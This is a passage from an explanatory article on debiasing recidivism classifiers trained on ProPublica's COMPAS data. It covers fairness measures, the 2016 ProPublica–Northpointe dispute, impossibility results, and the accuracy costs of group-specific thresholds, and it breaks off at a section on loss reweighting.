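# Fairness and accuracy when debiasing a recidivism classifier on the COMPAS data

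## The COMPAS data, the prediction task and the measures of fairness

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to offend again. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, sells it to courts and corrections agencies in the United States. It gives each defendant scores from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 "low" risk, 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". Judges can consult the scores when they decide on bail or pass sentence.

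In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation of COMPAS scores in one Florida county, and released the records behind it. These records have since become a standard test dataset in algorithmic fairness, the branch of machine learning that studies how automated predictions treat different groups. Researchers use them to train their own classifiers, models that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. Such classifiers tend to make different kinds of mistakes about Black and white defendants. Debiasing a classifier means changing its training, structure or decision rule so that its mistakes, or the predictions themselves, are spread more evenly across the two groups. Most of the research is about how much accuracy is lost by doing this, and the answer depends heavily on what the records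 contain and which measure of fairness the researcher picks.

### What ProPublica collected

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters assembled the data. They made a public records request to the Broward County Sheriff's Office and obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. Broward County uses COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial, so they discarded scores from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people. They then downloaded criminal records up to 1 April 2016 from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. Misspelt names and wrong dates caused some incorrect matches, and a check of 400 random cases found an error rate of 3.75 per cent.

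ProPublica based its definition of reoffending on Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which describes the recidivism score as a forecast of a new misdemeanour or felony within two years. A person counts as a reoffender if, within two years of the assessment, police arrested them for a new offence that led to a jail booking. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing do not count. Because the label records arrests, someone who committed a new crime but was not arrested for it appears in the data as a non-reoffender.

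Researchers use several samples of the COMPAS data, which differ in size. ProPublica computed its headline error rates on 7,214 people with a full two years of follow-up. Other parts of its analysis needed the criminal case behind each score, so the reporters dropped people with no arrest or charge within 30 days of the assessment, which left 6,172. Of these, 3,175 are Black and 2,103 are white, and these 5,278 people form the usual sample for fairness research. Some researchers instead start from the larger file and keep its 6,150 Black and white defendants. The rates differ by a percentage point or two between samples, so a disagreement of about that size between two papers may come from the choice of sample. Barenstein (2019) showed in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that the two-year files also contain a processing mistake.

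### Auditing the score and training a classifier

ProPublica audited the scores that Northpointe's software had issued. It treated any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and compared those predictions with the arrests. The reporters chose that cutoff because, according to Northpointe's guide, medium and high scores attract more interest from supervision agencies than low ones.

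Debiasing studies use the same data but usually set the COMPAS score aside. Researchers train their own model on part of the data to predict the two-year label, typically from age, sex, number of prior offences, juvenile record and the seriousness of the current charge. They measure its accuracy and fairness on the rest, and the debiasing adjustment then applies to this model. Northpointe's software is proprietary and outsiders cannot retrain it, so researchers who claim to have "debiased COMPAS" have nearly always debiased their own model, trained on ProPublica's file. That model's fairness gaps depend on the features, model type and cut-off they chose, and can differ considerably from those in the commercial score.

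### The audit in figures

The audit is still the natural reference point. *Demo*, a worked example from Responsibly, a Python library for fairness analysis, repeats the audit on the 5,278 Black and white defendants.

Every defendant falls into one of four cells, depending on their score and whether arrest records show that they reoffended. A true positive (TP) scored above 4 and reoffended, and a false positive (FP) scored above 4 and did not. A true negative (TN) scored 4 or below and did not reoffend, and a false negative (FN) scored 4 or below and did. Among Black defendants, there were 1,188 true positives, 641 false positives, 873 true negatives and 473 false negatives. Among white defendants, there were 414, 282, 999 and 408, respectively. All the rates in the table are calculated from these eight counts. The gap is the Black rate minus the white rate, computed before rounding.

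| Quantity | Formula | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all | 0.523 | 0.391 | +0.132 |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all | 0.576 | 0.331 | +0.245 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.423 | 0.220 | +0.203 |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 0.285 | 0.496 | −0.212 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.650 | 0.595 | +0.055 |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | 0.649 | 0.710 | −0.061 |
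| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 0.649 | 0.672 | −0.023 |

The base rate is the share of defendants with a new arrest on record, regardless of their score. It was 52 per cent for the Black defendants and 39 per cent for the white defendants. Precision is the share of high scorers who reoffended, and negative predictive value is the share of low scorers who did not.

Accuracy is nearly the same for both groups, but false positives are more common than false negatives among Black defendants (641 to 473) and less common among white defendants (282 to 408). Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have scored above 4.

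### The measures of fairness

Each common measure of group fairness requires one or two of these rates to be equal across groups. In the formulas below, B and W stand for the Black and white groups, SR for the selection rate, FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and TPR for the true positive rate, which is 1 − FNR.

| Measure | Requirement | Formula | Value for COMPAS scores above 4 |
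|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity (statistical parity) | The classifier flags the same share of each group | SR(B) − SR(W) = 0 | +0.245 |
| Disparate impact ratio | The same requirement, written as a ratio | SR(B) / SR(W) = 1 | 1.74 |
| Equal opportunity | It catches the same share of each group's reoffenders | TPR(B) − TPR(W) = 0 | +0.212 |
| Equalised odds | Both error rates match across groups | FPR(B) − FPR(W) = 0 and FNR(B) − FNR(W) = 0 | +0.203 and −0.212 |
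| Average odds difference | A one-number summary of equalised odds | ½ [(FPR(B) − FPR(W)) + (TPR(B) − TPR(W))] = 0 | +0.207 |
| Predictive parity | Those it flags reoffend at the same rate in each group | Precision(B) − Precision(W) = 0 | +0.055 |
| Equal accuracy | It is right equally often about each group | Accuracy(B) − Accuracy(W) = 0 | −0.023 |

Demographic parity does not depend on who reoffended. A classifier that flagged exactly the people who went on to reoffend would still show a demographic parity gap of +0.132, the difference in base rates, but it would satisfy equalised odds because it would make no errors. This difference explains much of the disagreement over which measure a debiasing method should target. People who distrust the arrest records have a reason to prefer demographic parity, because it does not use those records, whereas equalised odds relies on the recorded outcomes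 being correct.

The average odds difference can be near zero even when neither error rate matches across groups, because it adds two signed gaps and a positive one can cancel a negative one.

Another measure, calibration, requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. A score of 7, for example, should mean the same risk for a Black defendant as for a white one. Calibration applies to every score on the scale, whereas predictive parity requires only that people above a single cut-off, taken together, reoffend at the same rate in each group.

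A classifier can do well on all of these measures and still predict reoffending poorly, so fairness figures mean little without accuracy figures. For example, a rule that flags nobody has equal selection rates and equal error rates in both groups, but on this sample it would be right 53 per cent of the time, which is the share of defendants who did not reoffend.

Papers also differ on which outcome they call positive, which causes confusion. The tables above treat "will reoffend" as the positive prediction. Some papers code "no new arrest" as positive, because it is the favourable outcome for the defendant, and this swaps the two error rates. A "false positive" is then a reoffender who was predicted not to reoffend, and the false positive rates of the same audit become 0.285 for Black and 0.496 for white defendants. Precision becomes what the table above lists as negative predictive value,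 and equal opportunity requires equal false positive rates in the sense used here. The disparate impact ratio changes from 1.74 to 0.63, because it now compares the shares of each group with low scores (0.424 and 0.669). This differs from the inverse of 1.74, which is 0.57. Names vary as well. *Machine bias*, a 2025 conference paper by Farič and Bratko that shares its title with ProPublica's article, uses "predictive parity" for equal accuracy.

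### The dispute of 2016

Angwin and her co-authors at ProPublica concluded from the error rates that the software was biased against Black people. In their sample of 7,214 defendants, 45 per cent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend had scored above 4, compared with 23 per cent of the white ones. Among those who did reoffend, 48 per cent of white defendants and 28 per cent of Black defendants had scored 4 or below.

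Northpointe responded with a 37-page critique. According to equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, ProPublica had relied on classification statistics that did not account for the groups' different base rates. The company instead cited predictive parity and what it called accuracy equity, meaning that the score ranks people by risk about equally well in both groups. ProPublica's own figures support both claims. In its sample, 63 per cent of the Black defendants and 59 per cent of the white defendants with scores above 4 reoffended. ProPublica measured ranking by the chance that, of two defendants, the one who reoffends has the higher score, which was 62.3 per cent for Black defendants and 62.5 per cent for white defendants.

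Both sides read the central figures correctly, but they were answering different questions. A defendant who will not reoffend is concerned with the false positive rate, the chance that the tool flags someone like him anyway. A judge who sees a high score wants to know its precision, or how often such scores turn out to be right. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect classifier cannot in general equalise both measures.

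Northpointe also objected, less convincingly, that ProPublica had inflated the false positives by grouping medium scores with high ones. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* correctly replied that counting only high scores made the disparity worse, with Black non-reoffenders then three times as likely as white ones to be labelled high risk. But ProPublica was wrong to infer from the likelihood ratio that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. This ratio, the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. It is only the factor by which a score above 4 multiplies the odds of reoffending, and the two groups started at different odds. Black defendants in that sample started at about 1.06 to 1, and 1.06 × 1.61 gives odds of 1.70, or a 63 per cent chance. White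 defendants started at 0.65 to 1, and 0.65 × 2.23 gives 1.45, or 59 per cent. The high-scoring Black defendants therefore reoffended slightly more often, as ProPublica's original tables already showed.

ProPublica also ran a regression that controlled for age, sex, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and later reoffending, and reported that Black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to score above 4. Northpointe called the model misspecified. ProPublica replied that it had meant the model to look for an association between race and high scores, not to forecast reoffending. The result shows that the few variables in the file do not account for the whole difference in scores, but other answers on the COMPAS questionnaire, which the file lacks, might account for the rest.

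Whether the score is fair to both men and women depends on the measure, and neither ProPublica's standard nor Northpointe's consistently favours the tool or its critics. Downey, in *Algorithmic Fairness*, applied the same calculations to men and women in the larger sample and found almost identical error rates. The false positive rate was 32.4 per cent for men and 32.1 per cent for women, and the false negative rates were 37.1 and 39.2 per cent. By ProPublica's standard, the score therefore treats the sexes alike. But 64 per cent of the men with scores above 4 reoffended, compared with 51 per cent of the women, so the score is unfair to women by Northpointe's standard.

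### How accurate any model gets

Using a COMPAS score above 4 to predict reoffending gave the correct result for 65.8 per cent of the 5,278 defendants. Researchers have tried hard to improve on this accuracy, with little success.

The best-known comparison tests COMPAS against people with no training. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) recruited 400 people online and showed each of them short descriptions of 50 defendants, drawn from a set of 1,000 in ProPublica's file. Each description gave seven features, such as age, sex and criminal history, and participants learned after each guess whether they had been right. Individual guesses were correct about 62 per cent of the time. Pooling the guesses for each defendant raised accuracy to 67 per cent, compared with 65.2 per cent for COMPAS. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate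 than Web Survey Takers* (2018) describes this difference as statistically nil. Dressel and Farid also found that a simple linear model using only age and number of prior offences matched COMPAS.

Like COMPAS, the participants wrongly flagged Black non-reoffenders more often than white ones. In the figures that Farič and Bratko collect from the study, people who had no information about race wrongly flagged 37.1 per cent of Black and 27.2 per cent of white non-reoffenders. For COMPAS on the same defendants, the rates were 40.4 and 25.4 per cent.

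The vendor, equivant, disputed the comparison. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, it wrote that its risk scale uses six inputs, not the 137 that Dressel and Farid had counted, most of which are used for a separate assessment of a defendant's needs. If so, it is less surprising that two features predict as well as COMPAS, but the correction doesn't show that COMPAS predicts better. The company also suspected that the two-feature model had been tested on the data used to build it, which would inflate its measured accuracy. Farič and Bratko avoided this problem in their replication by training on 80 per cent of the defendants and testing on the other 20 per cent. They repeated the split ten times and got 66.5 per cent accuracy from the same two features. A test on defendants from another county would be a stricter check and closer to the external validation the company wanted.

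Whether people match the software depends on the set-up. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and found similar accuracies of 64 per cent for participants, 65 for COMPAS and 68 for a logistic regression, a standard linear model that outputs a probability. They then asked participants to predict arrests for violent crime, which only 11 per cent of the defendants had on record. COMPAS reached 89 per cent, while participants reached 83 with feedback on their predictions and 60 without it. A rule that flags nobody would also score 89 per cent. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* notes that commentators on expert evidence in court have used the 2018 result to argue that actuarial tools add nothing to lay judgement. The replication gives good reason to doubt so broad a reading. Debiasing research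 can use the narrower finding that, with the features in this file, accuracy on the two-year label does not get far past the mid-sixties.

More elaborate models do not improve accuracy either. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2018) presents an algorithm that finds a short list of if-then rules and proves that no other list does better on its training objective. One such list predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no new arrest for everyone else. These lists averaged 66.5 per cent accuracy on held-out data, compared with 66.0 for COMPAS. Eight other methods, including random forests and support vector machines, showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy from one another or from the rule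 lists. *VAR* (2025), which presents a tool for comparing many models of similar accuracy, also found that small decision trees are about as accurate as larger ones on the test data.

Even when Angelino and colleagues included race as a feature, none of their optimal rule lists used it. The lists still produced higher false positive rates for Black defendants and higher false negative rates for white defendants, much as COMPAS does. Black defendants in the data are younger on average and have more past crimes (an average of 4.4, against 2.6 for white defendants), so a rule based on age and prior crimes will flag more of them. Farič and Bratko conclude that the limit on accuracy and the pattern of errors come mostly from the data and the domain, and that the choice of model matters less. They add that unequal policing and sentencing probably shape the records.

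Realistic accuracy on this task is therefore about 65 to 70 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for flagging nobody. A debiasing method that loses three points of accuracy loses roughly a fifth to a quarter of the improvement the features provide over that baseline. In Angelino and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of the rule lists had a standard deviation of 1.8 points across tenths of the data, so a reported loss of half a point on a single split is hard to distinguish from chance.

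### Trade-offs and the Pareto front

A trade-off between accuracy and fairness exists when a researcher cannot improve one without giving up some of the other. Researchers usually display it as a Pareto front, the set of models that no other model dominates. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one.

As a small example, the table shows results for four models that Farič and Bratko trained on the COMPAS data. Accuracy is in per cent, and the gaps are in percentage points, Black minus white.

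| Model | Accuracy | False positive rate gap | False negative rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, six features | 67.2 | +13.9 | −25.0 |
| The same with race added | 67.1 | +15.9 | −26.9 |
| Logistic regression, age and priors | 66.5 | +14.6 | −25.2 |
| Decision tree, age and priors | 66.8 | +15.1 | −19.7 |

Suppose fairness means a small gap in false negative rates, in either direction. The six-feature regression is the most accurate model and the decision tree has the smallest gap, so neither dominates the other and both are on the Pareto front. The tree is 0.4 points less accurate than the regression, but its gap is 5.3 points smaller. The other two models are not on the front, because the six-feature regression is both fairer and more accurate than the version with race, as is the tree compared with the two-feature regression.

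When the gap is measured by the false positive rate instead, the six-feature regression has the smallest gap as well as the highest accuracy. It therefore dominates the other three models, and there is no trade-off among the four. Farič and Bratko had not tried to debias any of them, and accuracy differences of a few tenths of a point could easily reverse on other splits of the data. In debiasing experiments, researchers usually trace a front by training many models while increasing the strength of an adjustment in steps. One method then outperforms another where its models reach a smaller gap at the same accuracy, or a higher accuracy at the same gap.

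## Why fairness costs accuracy, and why the first gains are cheap

The shape of the Pareto front on the COMPAS data depends largely on the base rates of recidivism, which are 52 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. With rates that far apart, an imperfect classifier has to fail at least one common measure of fairness, and the most accurate rule usually fails several. Making that rule fairer means changing some decisions that were the best available guess. The first changes reduce accuracy very little because they affect the people closest to the decision threshold, who are nearly as likely to reoffend as not.

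### The identity behind the dispute

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a single equation ties together a classifier's base rate, precision and two error rates. It follows from counting. In a group of n people with base rate p, pn people reoffend, and the classifier flags a share 1 − FNR of them:

TP = pn × (1 − FNR)

Precision, which Chouldechova calls positive predictive value (PPV), is TP / (TP + FP). Solving for the false positives gives:

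FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV

The false positive rate is FP divided by the (1 − p)n people who did not reoffend, so:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The audit figures necessarily satisfy the equation. The false positive rate is 1.0971 × 0.5396 × 0.7152 = 0.423 for Black defendants and 0.6417 × 0.6812 × 0.5036 = 0.220 for white defendants, a ratio of 1.92. That ratio is the product of three factors: 1.71 from the difference in base rates, 1.42 from the higher share of Black reoffenders flagged, and 0.79 from the slightly higher precision for Black defendants.

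Suppose a redesigned tool had a precision of 0.62 and a false negative rate of 0.38 in both groups. The last two factors multiply to 0.38 for both groups, so the false positive rates are 1.097 × 0.38 = 0.42 for Black defendants and 0.642 × 0.38 = 0.24 for white defendants. Most of the gap that ProPublica reported would remain. The equation holds however the tool works, so a better algorithm cannot remove the conflict unless it predicts perfectly.

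A designer can still choose which measure to give up. One option is to keep precision equal and match the false positive rates by flagging fewer Black defendants who go on to reoffend. Chouldechova calculated that this would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to around 0.7. Letting precision differ is far less drastic, and she suggests it may be the better choice in some cases. On the sample of 5,278, a false positive rate of 0.3 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in both groups would give a precision of 0.69 for Black defendants and 0.56 for white defendants. Judges would then have reason to interpret the same flag differently depending on the defendant's race.

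*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that express a probability. It considers three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group, the average score among people who reoffend must be equal across the two groups, and so must the average among people who do not. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

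To see why, let y be the average score of those who reoffend and x the average score of those who do not. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so py + (1 − p)x = p, or x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved an approximate version: a tool can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. The COMPAS data are far from either exception, with accuracy in the mid-sixties and base rates 13 percentage points apart.

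### One threshold for everyone

These results show that fairness measures conflict with one another. To see why they also conflict with accuracy, it helps to ask which rule a decision-maker would choose with no fairness requirement at all. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, answered this for detention before trial. They defined the "immediate utility" of a rule as the benefit of the violent crimes it prevents minus the cost of the detentions:

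u = E[Y × d(X)] − c × E[d(X)] = E[d(X) × (r(X) − c)]

Here E is the average over defendants, and X is what the court knows about a person. Y is 1 if the person would commit a violent crime when released, d(X) is 1 if the rule detains them, and r(X) is their risk, the probability that Y is 1. The constant c, between 0 and 1, is the number of violent crimes one detention must prevent, on average, for its benefit to equal its drawbacks.

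Detaining a person with risk r therefore adds r − c to the total. The total is highest when the rule detains everyone whose risk is at least c and releases everyone else. The calculation does not depend on race, so the best rule uses the same threshold for all defendants.

Accuracy works the same way with c = 1/2. Flagging a person with risk r is correct with probability r, and clearing them is correct with probability 1 − r. Flagging is therefore more likely to be correct by 2r − 1, which is positive only when r is above 1/2. The most accurate rule flags everyone with a risk above 1/2, whatever their group.

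A fairness requirement usually replaces this threshold with a separate one for each group. If detention rates must be equal, the best rule ranks each group by risk and detains the same share from the top of each, so the cut-offs differ when the groups' risks differ. For equal false positive rates, Corbett-Davies and his co-authors showed that the best rule also uses a threshold within each group. Any other rule detains some people while releasing riskier members of the same group, and swapping them can lead to detaining more people who would have offended without changing the false positive rate. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) extends the result to classifiers that are allowed a small gap between groups, and finds group-specific thresholds for three common fairness measures.

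Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, analysed the trade-off more generally, including for classifiers that do not use race as an input. For those classifiers, the best threshold varies from person to person, depending on how strongly their other features predict race. Menon and Williamson also showed that the loss of accuracy depends on how closely the probability of the outcome aligns with the probability of belonging to the group. Demographic parity would not reduce accuracy if the features that predict reoffending carried no information about race, but in the COMPAS data, age and prior offences predict both.

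The trade-off can remain even when base rates are equal. Corbett-Davies and his co-authors simulated two groups with the same average risk but different spreads, and applying a single high threshold still meant detaining more of the group with the wider spread. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) concludes that when the features separate reoffenders from others better in one group, satisfying equal opportunity can mean using a worse classifier than necessary for one of the groups, even with equal base rates.

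### What parity cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the trade-off on ProPublica's data for 3,377 Black and white defendants. They trained a logistic regression that did not use race to predict an arrest for a violent crime within two years. It ranked held-out defendants by risk slightly better than the COMPAS violence score did (0.75 against 0.73, where 0.5 is chance). They then searched for the thresholds that would prevent as much violent crime as possible while detaining 30 per cent of defendants, the share COMPAS had scored 5 or higher. They averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data.

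| Requirement | Rise in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who are low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates (demographic parity) | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates at similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

Each row compares a rule with the single threshold, and "low risk" describes people the single threshold would have released. Under demographic parity, 17 per cent of detainees are low risk, which is about 5 per cent of all defendants. The rule detains these people and releases an equal number of higher-risk defendants in their place.

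The 9 per cent is a relative rise in violent crime among released defendants, so it cannot be compared directly with a loss of accuracy in percentage points. Few defendants commit violent crimes, so changing a small number of decisions can noticeably alter the number of those crimes while barely affecting overall accuracy. The figure also applies only to full parity at a fixed detention rate. A court that narrowed the gap only partway, or detained fewer people overall, would see a different change in violent crime.

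Separate thresholds also raise a legal difficulty, because a court could release a Black defendant and detain an equally risky white one. Corbett-Davies and his co-authors expect such a rule to trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard US courts apply to racial classifications. They suggest ways to reduce the harm while keeping one threshold, such as raising it for everyone, collecting better data, or replacing jail with community supervision.

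### The case for parity

A single threshold also has drawbacks, and they fall more heavily on Black defendants. In the same experiment, it detained 40 per cent of Black defendants and 18 per cent of white defendants. Among those who were not arrested for a violent crime, the figures were 32 per cent and 14 per cent. Kleinberg and his co-authors point out that people in this second comparison have done nothing to warrant the difference.

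Chouldechova showed that if a high score brings the maximum penalty and a low score the minimum, the average penalty for people who would not reoffend differs between the two groups by the range of penalties times the gap in false positive rates. With the audit's gap of 0.203, and penalties of either nothing or a year in custody, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve 2.4 months longer on average. Her regression, like ProPublica's, left part of the gap unexplained. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants had 2.6 times the odds of a high score, and 1.72 times after she adjusted for the other variables in the file.

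This argument supports equal error rates. Chouldechova finds demographic parity hard to justify in recidivism prediction, and the better argument for it is distrust of the arrest records. Police never solve most crimes. In 2015 they cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes, according to FBI figures she cites. If police catch Black offenders more often than white ones, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and some of the accuracy lost to parity is accuracy at predicting arrests rather than crimes. Corbett-Davies and his co-authors accept this concern but think it is weaker for violent crime, where the racial mix of people arrested roughly matches victims' reports. The concern is therefore stronger for the label that most debiasing research uses, which also counts new arrests for minor offences.

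Immediate utility also leaves out how a decision affects people later. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies this for loans. Lending to applicants just below the break-even point costs the lender little, and those who repay become better risks. The paper proves that if lending at the margin leaves applicants in a state that costs the lender less than refusing them would, a policy that gives no weight to the worse-off group is never the best in the long run, and some fairer policy is at least as good for both sides and better for one. The result needs further conditions for policies that equalise the groups partly by refusing more people in the better-off one. Experiments on US credit scores supported the theory.

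The same could be true of bail if release helps people keep a job and stay out of trouble, but credit data can't show whether it is. According to the paper, accuracy can also be a misleading measure of success. A lender's predictions can improve after deployment because borrowers who default become easier to identify as bad risks, which doesn't help those borrowers.

### Why the first gains are cheap

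Suppose a classifier flags people whose predicted risk is above 1/2, and its predictions are calibrated, so that a person with a predicted risk of 0.55 has a 55 per cent chance of a new arrest. To narrow the gap, a researcher raises the threshold for one group from 1/2 to 1/2 + d. The classifier now clears people in that group whose risk is between the two thresholds, instead of flagging them.

The number of people whose classification changes depends on the density f, the share of the group per unit of risk near the threshold. If f is roughly constant there, the share of the group whose classification changes is f × d.

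Each flipped person with risk r costs 2r − 1 in expected accuracy. This is zero at the old threshold and 2d at the new one, so it averages d. The total cost is the share flipped times the average cost:

accuracy lost = (f × d) × d = f × d²

The selection rate falls in proportion to d, while the cost grows with its square. The table uses f = 1.5.

| Change in threshold (d) | Share of the group flipped | Accuracy lost in that group |
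|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.5% | 0.375 points |
| 0.10 | 15% | 1.5 points |
| 0.20 | 30% | 6 points |

Doubling the change in selection rate quadruples the cost. The first 7.5 points cost 0.375 points of accuracy, and the next 7.5 cost 1.125.

A density of 1.5 is realistic for this task. If risks were spread evenly between 1/6 and 5/6, the density would be exactly 1.5, and a calibrated classifier would be right two-thirds of the time, about as often as the better models on the COMPAS data. Weak predictors put many people close to 1/2, where changing a decision reduces accuracy only slightly.

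The losses in the table apply to one group, so the effect on overall accuracy is smaller. The effect shrinks further if the researcher moves the two groups' thresholds in opposite directions. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) uses the known formula for the most accurate classifier at a given selection-rate gap. In that formula, each group's threshold moves from 1/2 by an amount inversely proportional to the group's size. Black defendants make up 60 per cent of the usual sample, so their threshold should move less than the threshold for white defendants.

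For example, if the gap is 24.5 points, as in the audit, and the density is 1.5 in both groups, thresholds of about 0.57 for Black defendants and 0.40 for white defendants would close the gap and lower overall accuracy by roughly 1 point. Closing half the gap would lower accuracy by about a quarter of a point. *Legally grounded fairness objectives* (2020), which puts a price on unfairness and looks for the configuration with the lowest total cost, reports similar thresholds on the COMPAS data, 0.54 and 0.41, which slightly favour African American defendants.

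Sakata and Fukuchi also proved a version that doesn't assume a constant density. The difference in accuracy between the fairest classifier and a more lenient one equals the sum of |2r − 1| over the people whose decisions differ between the two, divided by the total number of people. With a constant density, this reduces to the square law above. Where people's values of r cluster far from 1/2, the accuracy loss grows faster.

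How far to go along this curve is a question of values. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, argues that anyone who cares about both accuracy and fairness should score each separately and add the scores with weights, and that the weights are a matter for moral and political debate. Under the square law, the marginal loss of accuracy from narrowing the gap is zero at the starting point, so any positive value placed on narrowing it justifies some adjustment. Someone who would give up a tenth of a point of a group's accuracy for each point off the gap should stop at d = 0.05, where the marginal loss is 2d, or 0.1. A person who objects in principle to different thresholds for different races will reject even a small adjustment.

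### Where the argument fails

The accuracy loss grows with the square of the threshold change only when the threshold starts at 1/2, where accuracy peaks. From any other threshold t, lowering it by d reduces accuracy by f × d × (1 − 2t + d). At t = 0.3, with the same density f of 1.5, lowering the threshold by 0.05 reduces accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, nine times as much as at 1/2. Raising it by 0.05 increases accuracy by 2.6 points.

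Courts may well want a threshold that low. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. At 2.6 times, the best threshold is 1/(1 + 2.6), or 0.28. The first steps away from it lose little if the researcher weights errors by the same ratio, because the same reasoning holds around whichever threshold maximises the chosen objective. They lower or raise the result substantially only when the researcher reports plain accuracy. A researcher who trains for one objective and reports the other can therefore find almost any relationship between fairness and accuracy.

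Poor calibration has the same effect as a misplaced threshold. If 60 per cent of the people in a group with a stated risk of 0.5 reoffend, raising the group's threshold by 0.05 reduces accuracy by 1.9 points, while lowering it by the same amount improves accuracy by 1.1 points. Coarse scores may also make a small first step impossible. The COMPAS score has only ten values, so moving the threshold by one step changes the prediction for everyone with that score.

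Fairness can also improve without a loss of accuracy when the original model was not the best available. For instance, dropping race from Farič and Bratko's logistic regression slightly improved both. Langenberg, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Group Fairness and Accuracy in Automated Decision Making*, tested several approaches on the COMPAS data and a law-school dataset and concluded that accuracy and group fairness may benefit each other. These results are consistent with the theory, which compares the best classifier without a fairness requirement to the best one with it. A model that falls short of both classifiers has room to improve in accuracy and fairness. A debiasing method that loses no accuracy may therefore have started from a weak baseline.

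The derivation assumes that the researcher knows everyone's true risk, but in practice a model estimates it from a few thousand records. *Statistical Guarantees for Fairness Aware Plug-In Algorithms* (2021) shows that estimating risk makes the provable loss of accuracy larger than the ideal trade-off implies, so the trade-off also depends on sample size.

### Why exact parity forces an overshoot

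The square law is one reason to stop before the gap is fully closed. Another is that exact demographic parity, which closes the gap in selection rates, must open a different gap in the opposite direction.

A group's selection rate combines its true and false positive rates:

SR = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Let B be the group with the higher base rate and W the other, and suppose the classifier beats chance in W, so that TPR(W) is greater than FPR(W). Now suppose that neither rate is lower for B than for W. Replacing B's two rates with W's can then only reduce B's selection rate or leave it unchanged, so:

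SR(B) ≥ p(B) × TPR(W) + [1 − p(B)] × FPR(W)

The right-hand side equals SR(W) + [p(B) − p(W)] × [TPR(W) − FPR(W)]. Both brackets are positive, so SR(B) is greater than SR(W). Exact parity in selection rates therefore requires a lower true positive rate, a lower false positive rate, or both, for the group with the higher base rate.

In the audit, both rates are higher for Black defendants. An adjustment that equalizes selection rates must push at least one of those two rates for Black defendants below the rate for white defendants, so it overshoots on that measure. Neither careful tuning nor unlimited data would prevent this, and sampling noise is a separate cause of overshooting.

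Suppose a classifier satisfies equalised odds, with a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.3 in both groups. With the base rates in the COMPAS data, it flags 45.7 per cent of Black defendants and 41.7 per cent of white defendants. Closing the remaining 4-point gap must break equalised odds. If the researcher stops flagging 4 per cent of all Black defendants, choosing those with risks close to 1/2, about half of them will go on to reoffend. The Black true positive rate then falls to about 0.56 and the false positive rate to about 0.26. Selection rates are now equal, but among defendants who do not reoffend, white defendants are 4 points more likely to be flagged than Black defendants, and the classifier misses a larger share of Black reoffenders.

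Under equalised odds, the remaining gap in selection rates is the difference in base rates times TPR − FPR, which is 0.132 × 0.3, or about 0.04, in this example. Better prediction widens this gap because it raises TPR − FPR. With perfect prediction, every decision changed to close the gap would be a new mistake.

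## Experiments that reweight the training loss

Loss reweighting makes some defendants count for more than others in the quantity the model minimises during training. It has a similar effect to moving the threshold for flagging someone, which leaves the trained model unchanged. It is popular because most training software accepts a weight for each person, so a researcher can use it without editing the records or writing a new algorithm. On the COMPAS data, it usually narrows the gap between Black and white defendants and lowers accuracy by a few points at most. How far it narrows the gap is hard to predict, and some models reverse it.

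### How a weight changes what a model learns

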